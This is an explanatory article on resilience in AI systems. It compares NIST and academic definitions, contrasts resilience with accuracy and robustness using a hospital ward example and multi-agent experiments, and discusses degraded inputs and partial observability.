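# Resilience in AI systems: keeping essential capabilities when inputs are degraded

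## Where the definition comes from and what it says

An AI system is resilient if it can keep operating under adverse conditions, perhaps at a lower level, without losing the capabilities that matter most. Many definitions add that the system recovers afterwards and adapts to what has changed. Ecologists, computer scientists and safety researchers all used the word before anyone applied it to AI, and they did not all mean the same thing by it. (How well society withstands harm from AI is a separate subject.)

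A hospital system estimates, every few minutes, how likely each patient on a ward is to deteriorate. It reads heart rate and oxygen level from bedside sensors and blood results from the laboratory. Suppose that one night the laboratory is running three hours late and a sensor has slipped off a patient's finger. The system cannot wait for clean data, because patients may get worse in the meantime. It is resilient if it still raises the alarm for those in most danger, even if it gives up finer work such as forecasting how long each patient will stay. Continuing to run is not enough, because the system could still display reassuring scores when the readings behind them are missing.

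### The definition phrase by phrase

A useful definition of resilience comes from *Managing Information Security Risk* (Special Publication 800-39, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A task force of civilian, defence and intelligence agencies wrote it for federal agencies. According to NIST's glossary entry for *information system resilience*, a resilient system can continue to operate under "adverse conditions or stress". Its performance may be "degraded", provided that it maintains its "essential operational capabilities". It can also recover "to an effective operational posture in a time frame consistent with mission needs".

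NIST counts the environment in which an information system operates, including people, processes and facilities, as part of the system. A nurse on the ward who distrusts a score and checks the patient by hand is therefore part of the system. A ward can be resilient even if its model is not, which is easy to forget when people speak of a "resilient model".

The words "continue to operate" limit the definition to what a running system does once a disturbance begins, leaving out what its owners did beforehand. *System Resilience*, an article by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues in a reference work for systems engineers, calls this the reactive perspective. The resilience working group of INCOSE, the systems engineers' professional body, also wants to count actions taken before the disturbance.

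"Adverse conditions or stress" names no cause, so it covers both a power cut and a slipped sensor. Another definition in NIST's glossary, from the agency's guide to risk assessments (SP 800-30), covers only a system that is "under attack". Under that definition, the ward's bad night would not be a test of resilience. Brtis and colleagues define an adversity more broadly, as any condition that could degrade what a system delivers, whether it arises inside or outside the system, by malice or by accident. This suits AI better, since much of what degrades its inputs is not an attack.

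A "degraded" state implies two levels of performance, one that the designers intended and a lower one that users cannot do without. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) separates them for radio networks. With *p(t)* for performance at time *t*, operation is degraded when

*p*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *p(t)* < *p*<sub>intended</sub>

and the network has three possible statuses: normal, degraded and interrupted. The definition in SP 800-39 contains neither threshold. Whoever applies it has to supply both.

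The phrase "essential operational capabilities" sets the lower threshold. Without it, any system that kept running, however poorly, would qualify as resilient. The definition does not list these capabilities, which is sensible in a text meant for everything from mobile phones to weapons systems, but this leaves the owner with the hardest decision, which is choosing what counts as essential. The shortest variant in the NIST glossary keeps little beyond this requirement, defining resilience as the ability to "maintain required capability in the face of adversity".

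Recovery means returning to an "effective" posture, which need not be the original one, so a ward that returns to service with a spare sensor and a simpler score has recovered. The time allowed depends on "mission needs". Minutes may be too long for a patient in danger, while a monthly sales forecast could probably be down for a week without much harm. Nobody can test whether a system meets this half of the definition until someone sets the time limit as a number.

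### What changes when the system is a learned model

SP 800-39 addresses information systems in general and predates the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 by twelve years. Most AI systems now contain a learned model, and a few terms help explain what difference this makes.

A *model* is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. An *input* is whatever the model receives in use, such as a set of vital signs, a photograph or a paragraph of text. Developers train the model on many examples, the *training data*, using an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit those examples well. The model's behaviour comes from the examples rather than from rules someone wrote down, so its outputs are trustworthy only so far as later inputs resemble the training data.

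*Distribution shift* means that the cases a model handles in operation come from a different probability distribution than its training examples did. If *x* is an input and *y* is its correct answer, then *P*<sub>use</sub>(*x*, *y*) differs from *P*<sub>train</sub>(*x*, *y*). The inputs may change, as when a ward whose model learned from adults begins to admit children. The link between input and answer may change instead, as when a new drug slows the heart and a slow pulse no longer means what it used to.

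An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by observing, acting and using tools, such as a search engine or a hospital database. The results of its earlier actions become inputs to its later ones, so one bad input can cause errors in all the steps that follow. But an agent can also notice the mistake and go back to correct it within the same task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a metric for this, the share of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers from initial errors or ambiguities without help.

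*Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) applied the security definition to AI, merging several entries from the same glossary into one long sentence. Most of the parts are still recognisable. Risk management and contingency planning come from a guide to contingency planning (SP 800-34), the list of attacks, accidents and natural threats from a presidential directive on critical infrastructure (PPD-21), and the degraded state with its essential capabilities from SP 800-39. The merged definition is stricter about recovery, requiring a system to regain its "full operational capabilities", whereas SP 800-39 (2011) requires only an effective posture. A model that has to run permanently on a simpler backup could therefore meet the 2011 definition but not the new one.

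Their definition still refers to "an information system", but the survey that follows it covers problems particular to AI. Eigner and colleagues point out that malformed data can push an AI system into a state its designers never intended, and that models degrade over time because the world changes while the training data do not, an effect known as concept drift. They add that the usual accuracy figures measure performance on the test data and are a poor guide to performance on a wider range of data or at a later date. They also hold that no AI system is resilient if its use is marked by fundamental mistrust, but they then set this social aspect aside and cover only the technical one.

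The largest change concerns the word "operate". Conventional software often stops or reports an error when something it needs is missing, but a learned model returns an output for nearly any input in the right format. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories divides all its probability among those ten even when the picture shows none of them. On the ward, if the software fills the gap left by the slipped sensor with a typical value, the model still produces a risk score on time, and the score looks like any other.

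Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes a bank that uses a model to score loan applications and gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model still scores every application within its time limit and every availability measure stays normal, but its estimates fit the new customers less and less well. If the bank defines failure as an outage longer than a set number of hours, it records no failure. In Shelby's words, the service was "continuously available and continuously wrong". Shelby recommends monitoring the inputs and the quality of the outputs, and deciding in advance how far the estimates may drift before the service counts as having failed. Applied to SP 800-39, this means that a model "operates" only while its answers remain good enough for the essential task. The 2011 text does not include this condition, which was hardly necessary for a database or a payment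 line.

### Older meanings of the word

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the ecologist C. S. Holling drew a still-useful distinction between stability and resilience. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and persist, with the relationships among the system's parts intact. Holling judged the forests of eastern Canada highly unstable and, for that reason, enormously resilient. An insect, the spruce budworm, had broken out there six times since the early 1700s, each time destroying much of the mature balsam fir. Between outbreaks the fir crowded out spruce and birch. The outbreaks allowed those trees to grow back, which kept the whole community going.

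In the security definition, keeping essential capabilities through a disturbance resembles Holling's resilience, and recovering in good time is closer to his stability. Holling also warned that managing a system for constant output, such as a maximum sustained yield of fish, may make it steadier but less resilient. The idea of resilience reached engineering early. Lindseth notes in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* that Amory and L. Hunter Lovins credited Holling when they called for a "design science of resilience" in their book *Brittle Power*.

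In computing, "resilience" had long been a near-synonym for fault tolerance. Jean-Claude Laprie, a French computer scientist, gave it a separate meaning in a June 2008 conference paper, "From Dependability to Resilience". Dacier, a security researcher, quotes the definition as "the persistence of service delivery that can justifiably be trusted, when facing changes". In the slides titled *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie sorts these changes by nature (functional, environmental or technological), by how foreseeable they are, and by whether they take seconds or years.

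The phrase "justifiably be trusted" adds a requirement that "operate" lacks. A system that keeps giving wrong answers on time does not meet Laprie's definition, because nobody has good reason to trust it. Laprie also distinguishes signalled failures from unsignalled ones, and failures of content from failures of timing. The loan model's failure is an unsignalled failure of content, a type that computer scientists had a name for long before learned models made it common.

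By 2015 there were so many definitions that David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University, set about sorting them. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, found four ideas under one label:

- *Rebound* is the return to equilibrium after a shock.
- *Robustness*, which some authors treat as a synonym for resilience, is the ability to absorb disturbances. A presentation on the website of the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), limits it to disruptions that engineers have already modelled well.
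- *Graceful extensibility* is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system to the edge of what it can handle.
- *Sustained adaptability* is the ability to go on adapting through repeated cycles of change.

Improving one of these can make another worse. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make rebound harder.

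Woods focuses on graceful extensibility, which *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) defines as the opposite of brittleness. Brittleness is the sudden collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundary. Whether a system avoids this depends on how much capacity it has left to respond. For example, staff can check a patient by hand when one sensor fails, but if thirty fail, there are too few staff to check every patient, and a system that had coped all evening may collapse within minutes. Woods calls this exhaustion of capacity "saturation".

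The concept does not apply neatly to AI. The evidence that Woods cites comes largely from people improvising in hospitals, armies and engineering teams. A trained model with fixed parameters cannot call on extra resources by itself, so any ability to adapt beyond its normal limits has to come from the design around it. An agent that can switch to a different tool when one breaks is closer to what Woods describes. SP 800-39 does not distinguish between conditions that designers foresaw and those they did not, and a system that handles only the foreseen kind could easily look resilient until it meets an unforeseen one.

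### Four stages, and how many of them the definition covers

A resilient system handles a disturbance in stages. *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues, 2023) takes four stages from a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report on natural disasters and applies them to AI.

During *preparation*, before any disturbance occurs, engineers simulate disturbances, remove known weaknesses, install detection methods and plan backups. During *absorption*, the system withstands the disturbance, if possible without loss. If some loss is unavoidable, the system degrades gracefully, prioritizing core operations for as long as possible. Designers can prepare for this by defining an ordered set of less functional states, each an acceptable compromise. *Recovery* restores the lost functions as quickly and cheaply as possible. *Adaptation* changes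 the system so that it copes better with future threats.

Moskalenko and colleagues complain that AI research usually covers only one part of resilience but calls it resilience. Some studies measure how well a model absorbs a disturbance but not how fast it recovers, and others do the reverse. Official definitions also differ in which parts they cover. The table compares the variants in the NIST glossary, and the merged version for AI, with the four stages.

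| Definition | Preparation | Absorption | Recovery | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-39 | – | Essential capabilities continue, degraded if necessary | To an effective posture, in time for the mission | – |
| SP 800-30 | – | Under attack only | Rapid, after a successful attack | – |
| SP 800-34 | Risk, contingency and continuity planning | – | Quick | Quick, to known or unknown changes |
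| PPD-21 | Prepare | Withstand | Rapid | To changing conditions |
| SP 800-160, short form | – | Required capability continues | – | – |
| Eigner and colleagues | Anticipate and prepare | Withstand, degraded if necessary | To full capability | To attacks and adverse conditions |

The definition in SP 800-39 covers the ability to withstand and recover from adverse conditions, but not to anticipate or adapt to them. MITRE's *Cyber Resiliency and the Risk Management Framework* (2021) treats withstanding and recovering as the minimum common to the US government's definitions, though the contingency-planning definition mentions only recovery. NIST's later volume on cyber resiliency includes all four abilities. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), which deals with AI spread across sensors, small devices and nearby servers, also includes anticipation and adaptation, and requires that any loss of performance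 stay within bounds.

"Adapt" has two meanings in these texts. In PPD-21, a system adapts to conditions as they change, possibly in the middle of a disturbance. In the scheme of Moskalenko and colleagues, adaptation means preparing for the next disturbance. A ward system that switches to a score built for missing blood results has adapted in PPD-21's sense. It adapts in the second sense only if someone, or some automatic process, uses what happened that night to change the system before the laboratory falls behind again.

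A learned model can hardly do without the outer stages. Its response to a missing reading depends heavily on its training data, which its developers chose long before the sensor slipped. Moskalenko and colleagues also include detection in preparation, while SP 800-39 does not mention detection. Unlike a server that crashes, the ward's model shows no obvious sign of failure, so unless someone has built in a way to detect the missing reading, nothing prompts the system to fall back on a simpler score or call the nurse.

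## How resilience differs from accuracy and robustness

The ward's model could do very well in the hospital's tests and still fail on a night when laboratory results arrive late. Those tests use complete, punctual data, so they measure the model's *standard accuracy*, which is how often it is right on clean inputs like those its developers expected. *Robustness* is how well it maintains its performance under varied or disturbed conditions. *Resilience* depends on whether its most important functions survive the disturbance and whether its performance recovers afterwards.

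Standard accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*, where *f* is the model and the case (*x*, *y*) comes from *P*<sub>train</sub>. A robustness score is the probability that *f*(*u*(*x*)) = *y*, where *u* is a disturbance applied to each input. A tester can measure either one on unrelated cases, taken in any order. To measure resilience, the tester must record performance over time, *p*(*t*), and compare it with a minimum level and a deadline for recovery.

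A model can keep nearly all its accuracy and still lose its essential function. Suppose that 5 patients in every 100 are getting worse and that, without blood results, the model rates everyone as stable. It is still right about 95 patients in 100, but it no longer alerts the ward to any of the patients who are getting worse.

### Three systems in fog

The three measures can rank the same systems differently. In an invented example, three systems count vehicles at a junction so that the traffic lights can adjust to demand. If a system counts fewer than 70% of vehicles correctly, the lights do worse than a fixed timer would. The city also wants accuracy back to at least 90% within ten minutes of fog lifting.

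| System | Clear weather | In fog | Ten minutes after the fog lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-weather model | **98%** | 45% | 80% |
| Fog-trained model | 91% | **85%** | 84% |
| Switching system | 95% | 72% | **94%** |

The clear-weather model has the best standard accuracy. It follows each vehicle from frame to frame, but loses them all in fog and then takes a long time to rebuild its counts. The fog-trained model is the most robust, but it uses a sharpening filter that stays on after the fog lifts and spoils the clear pictures. The switching system falls back on sensors in the road, which count less accurately, and returns to the camera when the view clears. It is the only one that meets both of the city's requirements.

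If the city had required only 80% after the fog, the fog-trained model would have passed too, and its higher score in fog might have made it the better choice. The systems' ranking on resilience depends on the limits the city chose, while their rankings on accuracy and robustness come directly from their scores.

### When "robustness" means accuracy

Some writers use "robustness" for what machine-learning researchers normally call standard accuracy. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats robustness and accuracy as a single requirement, which it loosely explains as how "adequate" or "correct" a model's outputs are. On that reading, the clear-weather model is the most robust of the three as long as there is no fog. But the same text also distinguishes the two terms when it describes a trade-off between them, in which one model may be slightly less accurate but perform similarly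 across camera types and lighting conditions.

*Defining AI Agents* includes a metric that confuses resilience, robustness and accuracy. Its "chain robustness score" is listed among resilience metrics and is defined as the percentage of workflows with at least three steps in which an agent stays logically consistent. The formula doesn't include any disturbance, so an agent can score 100% on clean inputs, and the metric in effect measures ordinary success on longer tasks.

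### Separate formulas for robustness and resilience

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured clean performance, robustness and resilience on the same trained systems in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The systems were teams of agents that learn by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving rewards. A *policy*, *π*, is the learned rule that picks each agent's next action from what it has observed so far. The policy's *return* is the sum of the rewards *r*<sub>*t*</sub> over an episode, with a discount factor *γ* that makes later rewards count for less. The expected return without disturbance, which Li and colleagues call cooperation, corresponds to standard accuracy.

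Robustness is the expected return while the disturbance *u* persists:

*J*<sub>robust</sub>(*π*) = E<sub>*u*∼*U*</sub> E<sub>*s*₀∼*ρ*₀</sub> E<sub>*π*,*u*</sub> [ Σ<sub>*t*≥0</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> *r*<sub>*t*</sub> ]

Here *U* is the range of disturbances, which the authors call uncertainties, and *s*₀ is an ordinary starting state. Resilience is the expected return from a disturbed state *s*ᵤ, counted from the moment *t*ᵤ at which the disturbance has stopped:

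*J*<sub>resilience</sub>(*π*) = E<sub>*u*∼*U*</sub> E<sub>*s*ᵤ∼*ρ*ᵤ</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub> [ Σ<sub>*t*≥*t*ᵤ</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> *r*<sub>*t*</sub> ]

The two formulas differ in their innermost expectation. In the robustness formula, this expectation depends on both *π* and *u*, because the disturbance continues to affect every step. In the resilience formula, it does not depend directly on *u*, which affects the result only through the state it left behind. Neither formula includes a minimum level or a deadline, although the discount factor gives a quick recovery a higher score than a slow one.

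The experiments covered 18 tasks in four simulated environments: robotic hands that pass and stack objects, swarms of small drones, traffic control, and voltage control in a power grid. Li and colleagues trained policies without disturbances, using three standard algorithms. They varied 15 hyperparameters (settings, such as learning rate, that developers fix before training) one at a time, which gave 34 variants. Then they froze the policies and exposed them to 13 types of uncertainty. Six types distorted what the agents observed, six distorted their actions, and one changed the environment itself, for example by altering an object's mass. The distortions ranged from random noise to attacks trained to do as much harm as possible, and they affected either every agent slightly or one agent badly.

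To test resilience, the researchers started a new, undisturbed episode from the state that a disturbed run had reached. One clean test, 13 robustness tests and 13 resilience tests made 27 settings. With five random seeds, the total was 5 × 27 × 18 × 34 = 82,620 experiments.

Under mild disturbances, policies that did well on clean inputs also tended to be robust and resilient. This link weakened roughly linearly as the disturbances did more damage. Li and colleagues report *r* = 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience, but these figures measure how closely the weakening follows a straight line, not how strong the link is. Under severe disturbances, robustness and resilience had little relation to each other either. A good clean score is therefore least informative under severe disturbances, when a buyer would most like to rely on it.

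Robustness to one kind of disturbance was also a poor guide to robustness to another, so calling a system robust means little without naming the disturbance. Policies that coped with noise in their actions could fail when the noise was in their observations, and policies that coped with slight disturbances to every agent could fail when a large one hit a single agent. The algorithm MADDPG did best against disturbed actions, which the researchers attribute to the noise it adds to the agents' actions throughout training.

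Clean performance also often levelled off during training while robustness and resilience kept changing, so measuring only clean performance can miss important changes. When Li and colleagues kept the version with the best combined score instead of the last one, clean performance rose by 2.85% on average and resilience by 2.48%, but robustness by 13.62%.

These results complicate the supposed trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *MLHOps* (2023), a survey of machine learning in healthcare, attributes the trade-off mainly to robust models learning different features from data, which may reduce their accuracy. Yet in the experiments of Li and colleagues, choosing the best hyperparameters for each task improved clean performance by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. The trade-off may still hold, because the comparison was with default settings, and a badly tuned system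 can improve in every respect before further gains in one require losses in another.

### Resilient but not robust, and the reverse

Two of the drone tasks show how the scores can differ. In one, two drones fly to separate goals while an attacker adds small, misleading errors to their observations. During the attack, both drones reach roughly the right area but drift off their exact goals. Once the attack stops, they fly to their goals about as well as they would have without it. This policy is resilient but not robust by Li and colleagues' formulas.

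In the other task, two drones share one goal, and the disturbance adds more and larger obstacles. The drones still arrive, with minor collisions, so the policy is fairly robust. But it is not resilient, because the drones recover poorly when the researchers remove the disturbance and restart them from the state it had led to. One drone accelerates too fast, overshoots the goal and has to turn back, and then both struggle to hold their position.

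Li and colleagues attribute the failure to where the restarted drones begin, which is closer to the goal than in the other tests. The drones' observations there resemble those from training but call for a slightly different response, and the policy cannot distinguish the two situations. This is a real weakness, but an odd example of failing to recover, because nothing is broken and the drones are nearer their goal than usual. The test measures how well a policy handles an unfamiliar starting state, whether or not that state is a bad one. The researchers accept this when they describe resilience as a practical form of generalisation.

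### One night on the ward under three names

When the laboratory's blood results are late but the ward's system still raises the alarm for the patients in most danger, the system is resilient under NIST's definition in SP 800-39, because its essential capability survives. Li and colleagues' formulas would count this as robustness because the disturbance is still going on. They would measure resilience only from the time the blood results began to arrive again.

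*Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* offers a third name, *survivability*. The paper divides resilience into four dimensions, using its two thresholds, the intended and the minimum level of performance:

- *Robustness* keeps performance at the intended level without any change in what the system does.
- *Adaptability* keeps it there by changing the system's decisions or configuration.
- *Survivability* keeps performance above the minimum when it has dropped below the intended level, and then restores it.
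- *Recoverability* restores performance to the intended level after it has fallen below the minimum.

The ward's model is robust if its scores stay as good as usual without help when results are missing. It is adaptable if it has to switch to a score built for missing results and that score is just as good. On the night in question, it has stopped making its finer forecasts, so it counts as survivable provided that it later resumes them. The paper adds that adaptation can help at any stage, including after a failure, so the categories overlap in practice.

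The disagreement could mislead a buyer. A hospital that uses NIST's definition and asks for evidence of "resilience" wants to know how the system performs during the three hours without blood results. A supplier that tests resilience as Li and colleagues do would send figures for the period after the results return. Both would be using the word correctly by their own definitions, but the hospital wouldn't get the information it wanted.

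### Does resilience contain robustness, follow it or mean the same?

In the wireless paper, robustness is part of resilience. *Resilience* (Schweitzer, 2026), a keynote on social and economic systems, similarly treats resilience as a compromise between robustness and adaptivity, the ability to respond adequately to change. The argument for including robustness is that users care about the whole outcome. A patient does not mind whether the alarm kept working because the model tolerated the gap or because the system switched to another score. But "resilient" then covers very different strengths, and a supplier can use it for a product that resists small disturbances but never recovers from a large one. Woods separated rebound from robustness partly in response to this sort of vagueness. Some texts instead place resilience under robustness. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in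 Image Recognition* (2024), for example, cites a standard that lists resilience among the circumstances of robustness.

Other writers use robustness to mean resisting failure and resilience to mean recovering from it. *Disentangling Resilience from Robustness* (Zhu and Başar, 2024) illustrates this with a model of a system that is either working (*W*) or failed (*F*). When an event occurs, a working system fails with probability *φ*<sub>WF</sub>, and a failed one returns to work with probability *φ*<sub>FW</sub>. Robustness means keeping *φ*<sub>WF</sub> low, and resilience means keeping *φ*<sub>FW</sub> high. A perfectly robust system would need no resilience because it would never fail, but perfect robustness is too expensive or impossible. Designers therefore have to decide which events the system should resist and which it should recover from to keep the total cost as low as possible.

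If both probabilities stay constant from one time step to the next, the share of time that the system works, in the long run, is

*φ*<sub>FW</sub> / (*φ*<sub>WF</sub> + *φ*<sub>FW</sub>)

A system with a 1% chance of failing and a 10% chance of recovering at each step works about 91% of the time. Halving the chance of failure, which improves robustness, raises this to about 95%, and so does doubling the chance of recovery, which improves resilience. The two changes differ in how long outages last. The average outage stays at ten steps when the chance of failure is halved, but falls to five when the chance of recovery is doubled. If each step takes a minute, the second change is worth more on a hospital ward that can manage without the system for five minutes but not for ten. Faster recovery doesn't help when a failure does its harm immediately, so failures of that kind have to be prevented.

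The model has no degraded mode between working and failing, so it cannot represent the ward's night, although Zhu and Başar note that one can add more states. It also treats the two probabilities as separate numbers. According to *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016), they are linked, because robustness determines how much damage a system takes and recovery usually depends on the extent of the damage. A system with little robustness often fails beyond recovery.

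*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a working group from the aviation, rail and car industries, attributes robustness to a component and resilience to the system around it. A learned component has a normal range of conditions and a wider range in which its robustness still lets it do its job. Beyond that wider range the component fails, but a resilient system has other parts that can prevent a general failure. In the switching system, for example, the camera is useless in fog and the road sensors take over. Under still more extreme conditions, the whole system fails. This scheme is useful in practice because the people who build the model and those who build the system around it can see which part of the problem is theirs.

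Delseny and colleagues use "resilience" as a synonym for fault tolerance. *Trustworthy Edge AI* objects to equating the two because traditional fault tolerance assumes known kinds of failure and relatively fixed ways of recovering from them. An AI system also has to handle concept drift and inputs that an attacker has altered, neither of which necessarily looks like a component failure.

*MLHOps* distinguishes the terms by the size of the disturbance instead. A system is reliable if it performs well in unaltered conditions, robust if it does so in changed ones, and resilient if it does so despite a major disruption, such as an adversarial attack. That example undermines the scheme, because an adversarial attack is often a change too slight to see. *AIR5* (2018), an overview of priorities for AI research, notes that altering a single pixel may be enough to fool an image classifier. The disruption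 is major only in its effect, and the size of that effect depends on how robust the system already is.

*AIR5* uses "resilient" for models that retain high accuracy under attack, which most machine-learning researchers would call "robust". There is a case for treating the words as synonyms when a classifier labels one picture at a time with fixed parameters. Such a classifier carries nothing over from one picture to the next, so its accuracy returns as soon as the pictures are clean again, and it has nothing else to recover from. Resilience and robustness differ only when a system has a memory, as the clear-weather model does, or takes several steps in which early mistakes affect later ones.

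*Beyond Robustness* (2021) defines resilience in classifiers as a stricter kind of robustness. A robustness score depends on which examples are in the test set, and slightly different examples might have given a worse result. The paper therefore calls a classifier resilient on an input only if it is robust there and its answers are also stable at every neighbouring input, so the resilience score can never exceed the robustness score. This is a useful correction to robustness testing, but it doesn't cover recovery or essential functions.

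For systems that act over time, treating resilience and robustness as synonyms can hide a recovery. *CREATE* (2026) examines embodied AI in which a planner sets subtasks and a controller carries them out step by step. Its experiments inject errors into the computations and measure "resilience" by the share of tasks that succeed. The controller withstands many more errors than the planner, which the paper attributes to how often the system calls the controller. Presumably a later action can correct an earlier mistake. If so, the success rate combines errors that did no harm with errors that the controller recovered from, and a designer would need to tell them apart to improve the system.

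### Preparing for the worst or adjusting during operation

Behind the dispute over words lies a choice between two ways of designing a system. Bennis (2025), in *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems*, describes robustness as a *minimax* problem. In its general form, the designer looks for the design *d* that solves

min<sub>*d*</sub> max<sub>*u*∈*U*</sub> *L*(*d*, *u*)

where *L* is the loss that design *d* suffers under disturbance *u*. For each design, the designer finds the disturbance in *U* that does the most harm, and then picks the design for which this worst case is least bad. One can also see it as a zero-sum game against an opponent who chooses *u* and gains whatever the designer loses.

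This approach gives a guarantee for everything in *U* but none for anything outside it. Bennis gives the example of a network that withstands the failure of *N* nodes but not of more. Each increase in *N* takes more resources than the last, and preparing for every conceivable failure soon becomes impractical. Even inside *U*, according to the wireless paper, a design made for the worst case may do worse than an ordinary one on the many occasions when the worst case does not happen.

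Whether to prepare for the worst case depends on where the disturbance comes from. Zhu and Başar borrow the mathematician Norbert Wiener's distinction between a "Manichean" devil, who schemes to defeat the system, and an "Augustinian" one, who stands for chance. An attacker looks for weak points and needs only one, so the worst case is a sensible assumption. Fog occurs by chance, so an average over likely conditions may serve better. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues, 2025) allows for both approaches, and the robustness formula of Li and colleagues takes an average.

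Bennis sees resilience as the alternative to preparing for more and more events in advance. Designers accept that unforeseen events will happen and give the system the means to detect them and change its behaviour while it runs. By that standard, even the policies that Li and colleagues score for resilience are designs made in advance. Some recover well from a disturbance, but they all stay frozen throughout the tests and so learn nothing from it.

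Most designers will want both robustness and resilience. *Multi-Agent Learning for Resilient Distributed Control Systems* (2022) suggests robust design for common events, such as electrical noise, and resilient mechanisms for rare events that would be expensive to resist. The choice also depends on how severe the event is. Zhu and Başar describe a planner with a fixed budget who can either strengthen a network's links beforehand or repair them after a disaster. If the expected damage is moderate, it is best to spend most of the budget on a strong network at the start, which also serves people well from the first day, but if the expected damage is catastrophic, it is better to build a minimal network and keep the rest of the money for rebuilding.

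Adjusting during operation has its own drawbacks. The wireless paper mentions false alarms, which can make a system give up good performance for no reason, and the delay while it gathers enough measurements to choose a sensible response. Above all, the system can adjust only if it can observe the disturbance or its effects, and otherwise it has only the robustness its designers built in.

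## What degraded inputs are and what they make impossible

A *degraded input* is noisy, incomplete, late, wrong or ambiguous compared with what the system was designed to receive. The same conditions can therefore degrade one system's input and leave another's normal. Darkness, for example, seriously degrades images from an ordinary camera but has little effect on those from an infrared camera.

### Five kinds of degradation

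Degraded inputs differ in what has happened to the information they should carry. The examples in the table are invented.

| What has happened | Vision system | Robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or corruption | Fog blurs a road sign | Vibration adds jitter to the force readings | A scanner misreads letters in a document |
| Missing features or sensors | Mud covers one of two cameras | The camera on the wrist stops sending frames | Two pages of a contract are absent |
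| Delay or staleness | The video feed repeats its last frame | Position readings arrive half a second late | A search tool returns last year's prices |
| Plausible but wrong values | A sticker makes one sign look like another | A badly calibrated sensor places the arm 2 cm too far left | A database returns the record of a patient with the same name |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instructions | An operator asks for a count of "vehicles" and doesn't mention bicycles | Someone says "put the cup away" in a kitchen with three cupboards | A user asks for a summary of "the report" and attaches two |

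One kind of degradation can turn into another before the input reaches the model. On the ward, when software fills the slipped sensor's gap with a typical value, a missing reading becomes a plausible but wrong one. The degradation is then *silent*, meaning the input looks normal and carries no error signal.

Degradation may be accidental, like dirt on a road sign, or deliberate, like a sticker made to fool a classifier. Because attackers look for weak points, a good score on random corruptions does not guarantee that a system will withstand an attack. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) distinguish the two in *VLM-RobustBench* and test only corruptions that arise without an attacker.

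Degradation may also be temporary or permanent. Robot cameras drop out because of hardware faults, weak signals, or objects in the way, including the robot's own body, according to *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026). An arm that blocks the view for a second does little harm if the system has stored what was there. If the camera has failed permanently, that stored information becomes less accurate as the scene changes. When the picture first disappears, the system often cannot distinguish a brief blockage from a permanent failure.

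### Acting on a belief about the world

Even a perfect sensor shows only part of the world. A camera above a table does not show what is inside a closed box, and no bedside monitor shows directly whether a patient is about to get worse. This is called *partial observability*, and it means the system has to act on a belief about the state of the world, based on incomplete observations.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied techniques from operations research to planning when the state is only partially observable. The standard model has a set of states and a set of actions. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, write *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′, and *R*(*s*, *a*) for the reward. They add an observation function *O*, which gives the probability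 of each observation *o* after an action in a given state.

A *belief*, *b*, assigns a probability to every possible state. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief is

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*a*, *s*′, *o*) Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*)

The sum predicts how the world has changed since the last step. The observation function then gives more weight to the states that would make the new observation likely. The ∝ sign means the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1.

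Suppose 5% of the patients on the ward are getting worse, and a blood test is abnormal in 80% of them but in only 10% of the others. An abnormal result raises the probability that a patient is getting worse from 5% to about 30%, because 4% of all patients are getting worse and have an abnormal result, while 9.5% have an abnormal result but are not getting worse. A normal result lowers the probability to about 1%. If the result never arrives, for reasons unrelated to the patient's health, the probability stays at 5%.

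Each kind of degradation affects a different part of this calculation. Noise makes an observation similarly likely in many states, so the observation shifts the belief less. A missing reading doesn't shift the belief at all. A late reading describes an earlier state, so the system has to allow for what may have happened since. When a reading is plausible but wrong, the system interprets it with an observation function that no longer holds, and can assign a high probability to the wrong state. An ambiguous instruction leaves the state as clear as before but makes the reward uncertain, because it doesn't specify what the user wants.

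Most learned models never compute a belief explicitly, but the formula is still useful because it describes the best that any system could do with the same observations.

### What no later computation can restore

Let *X* be the state of the world, *Y* the degraded input and *Z* anything that a system computes from *Y* alone. The *mutual information I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. The *data processing inequality* states that

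*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

No later computation can restore information about the world that the input *Y* has lost. This limit also applies to larger models and longer chains of reasoning, because they still compute from *Y*.

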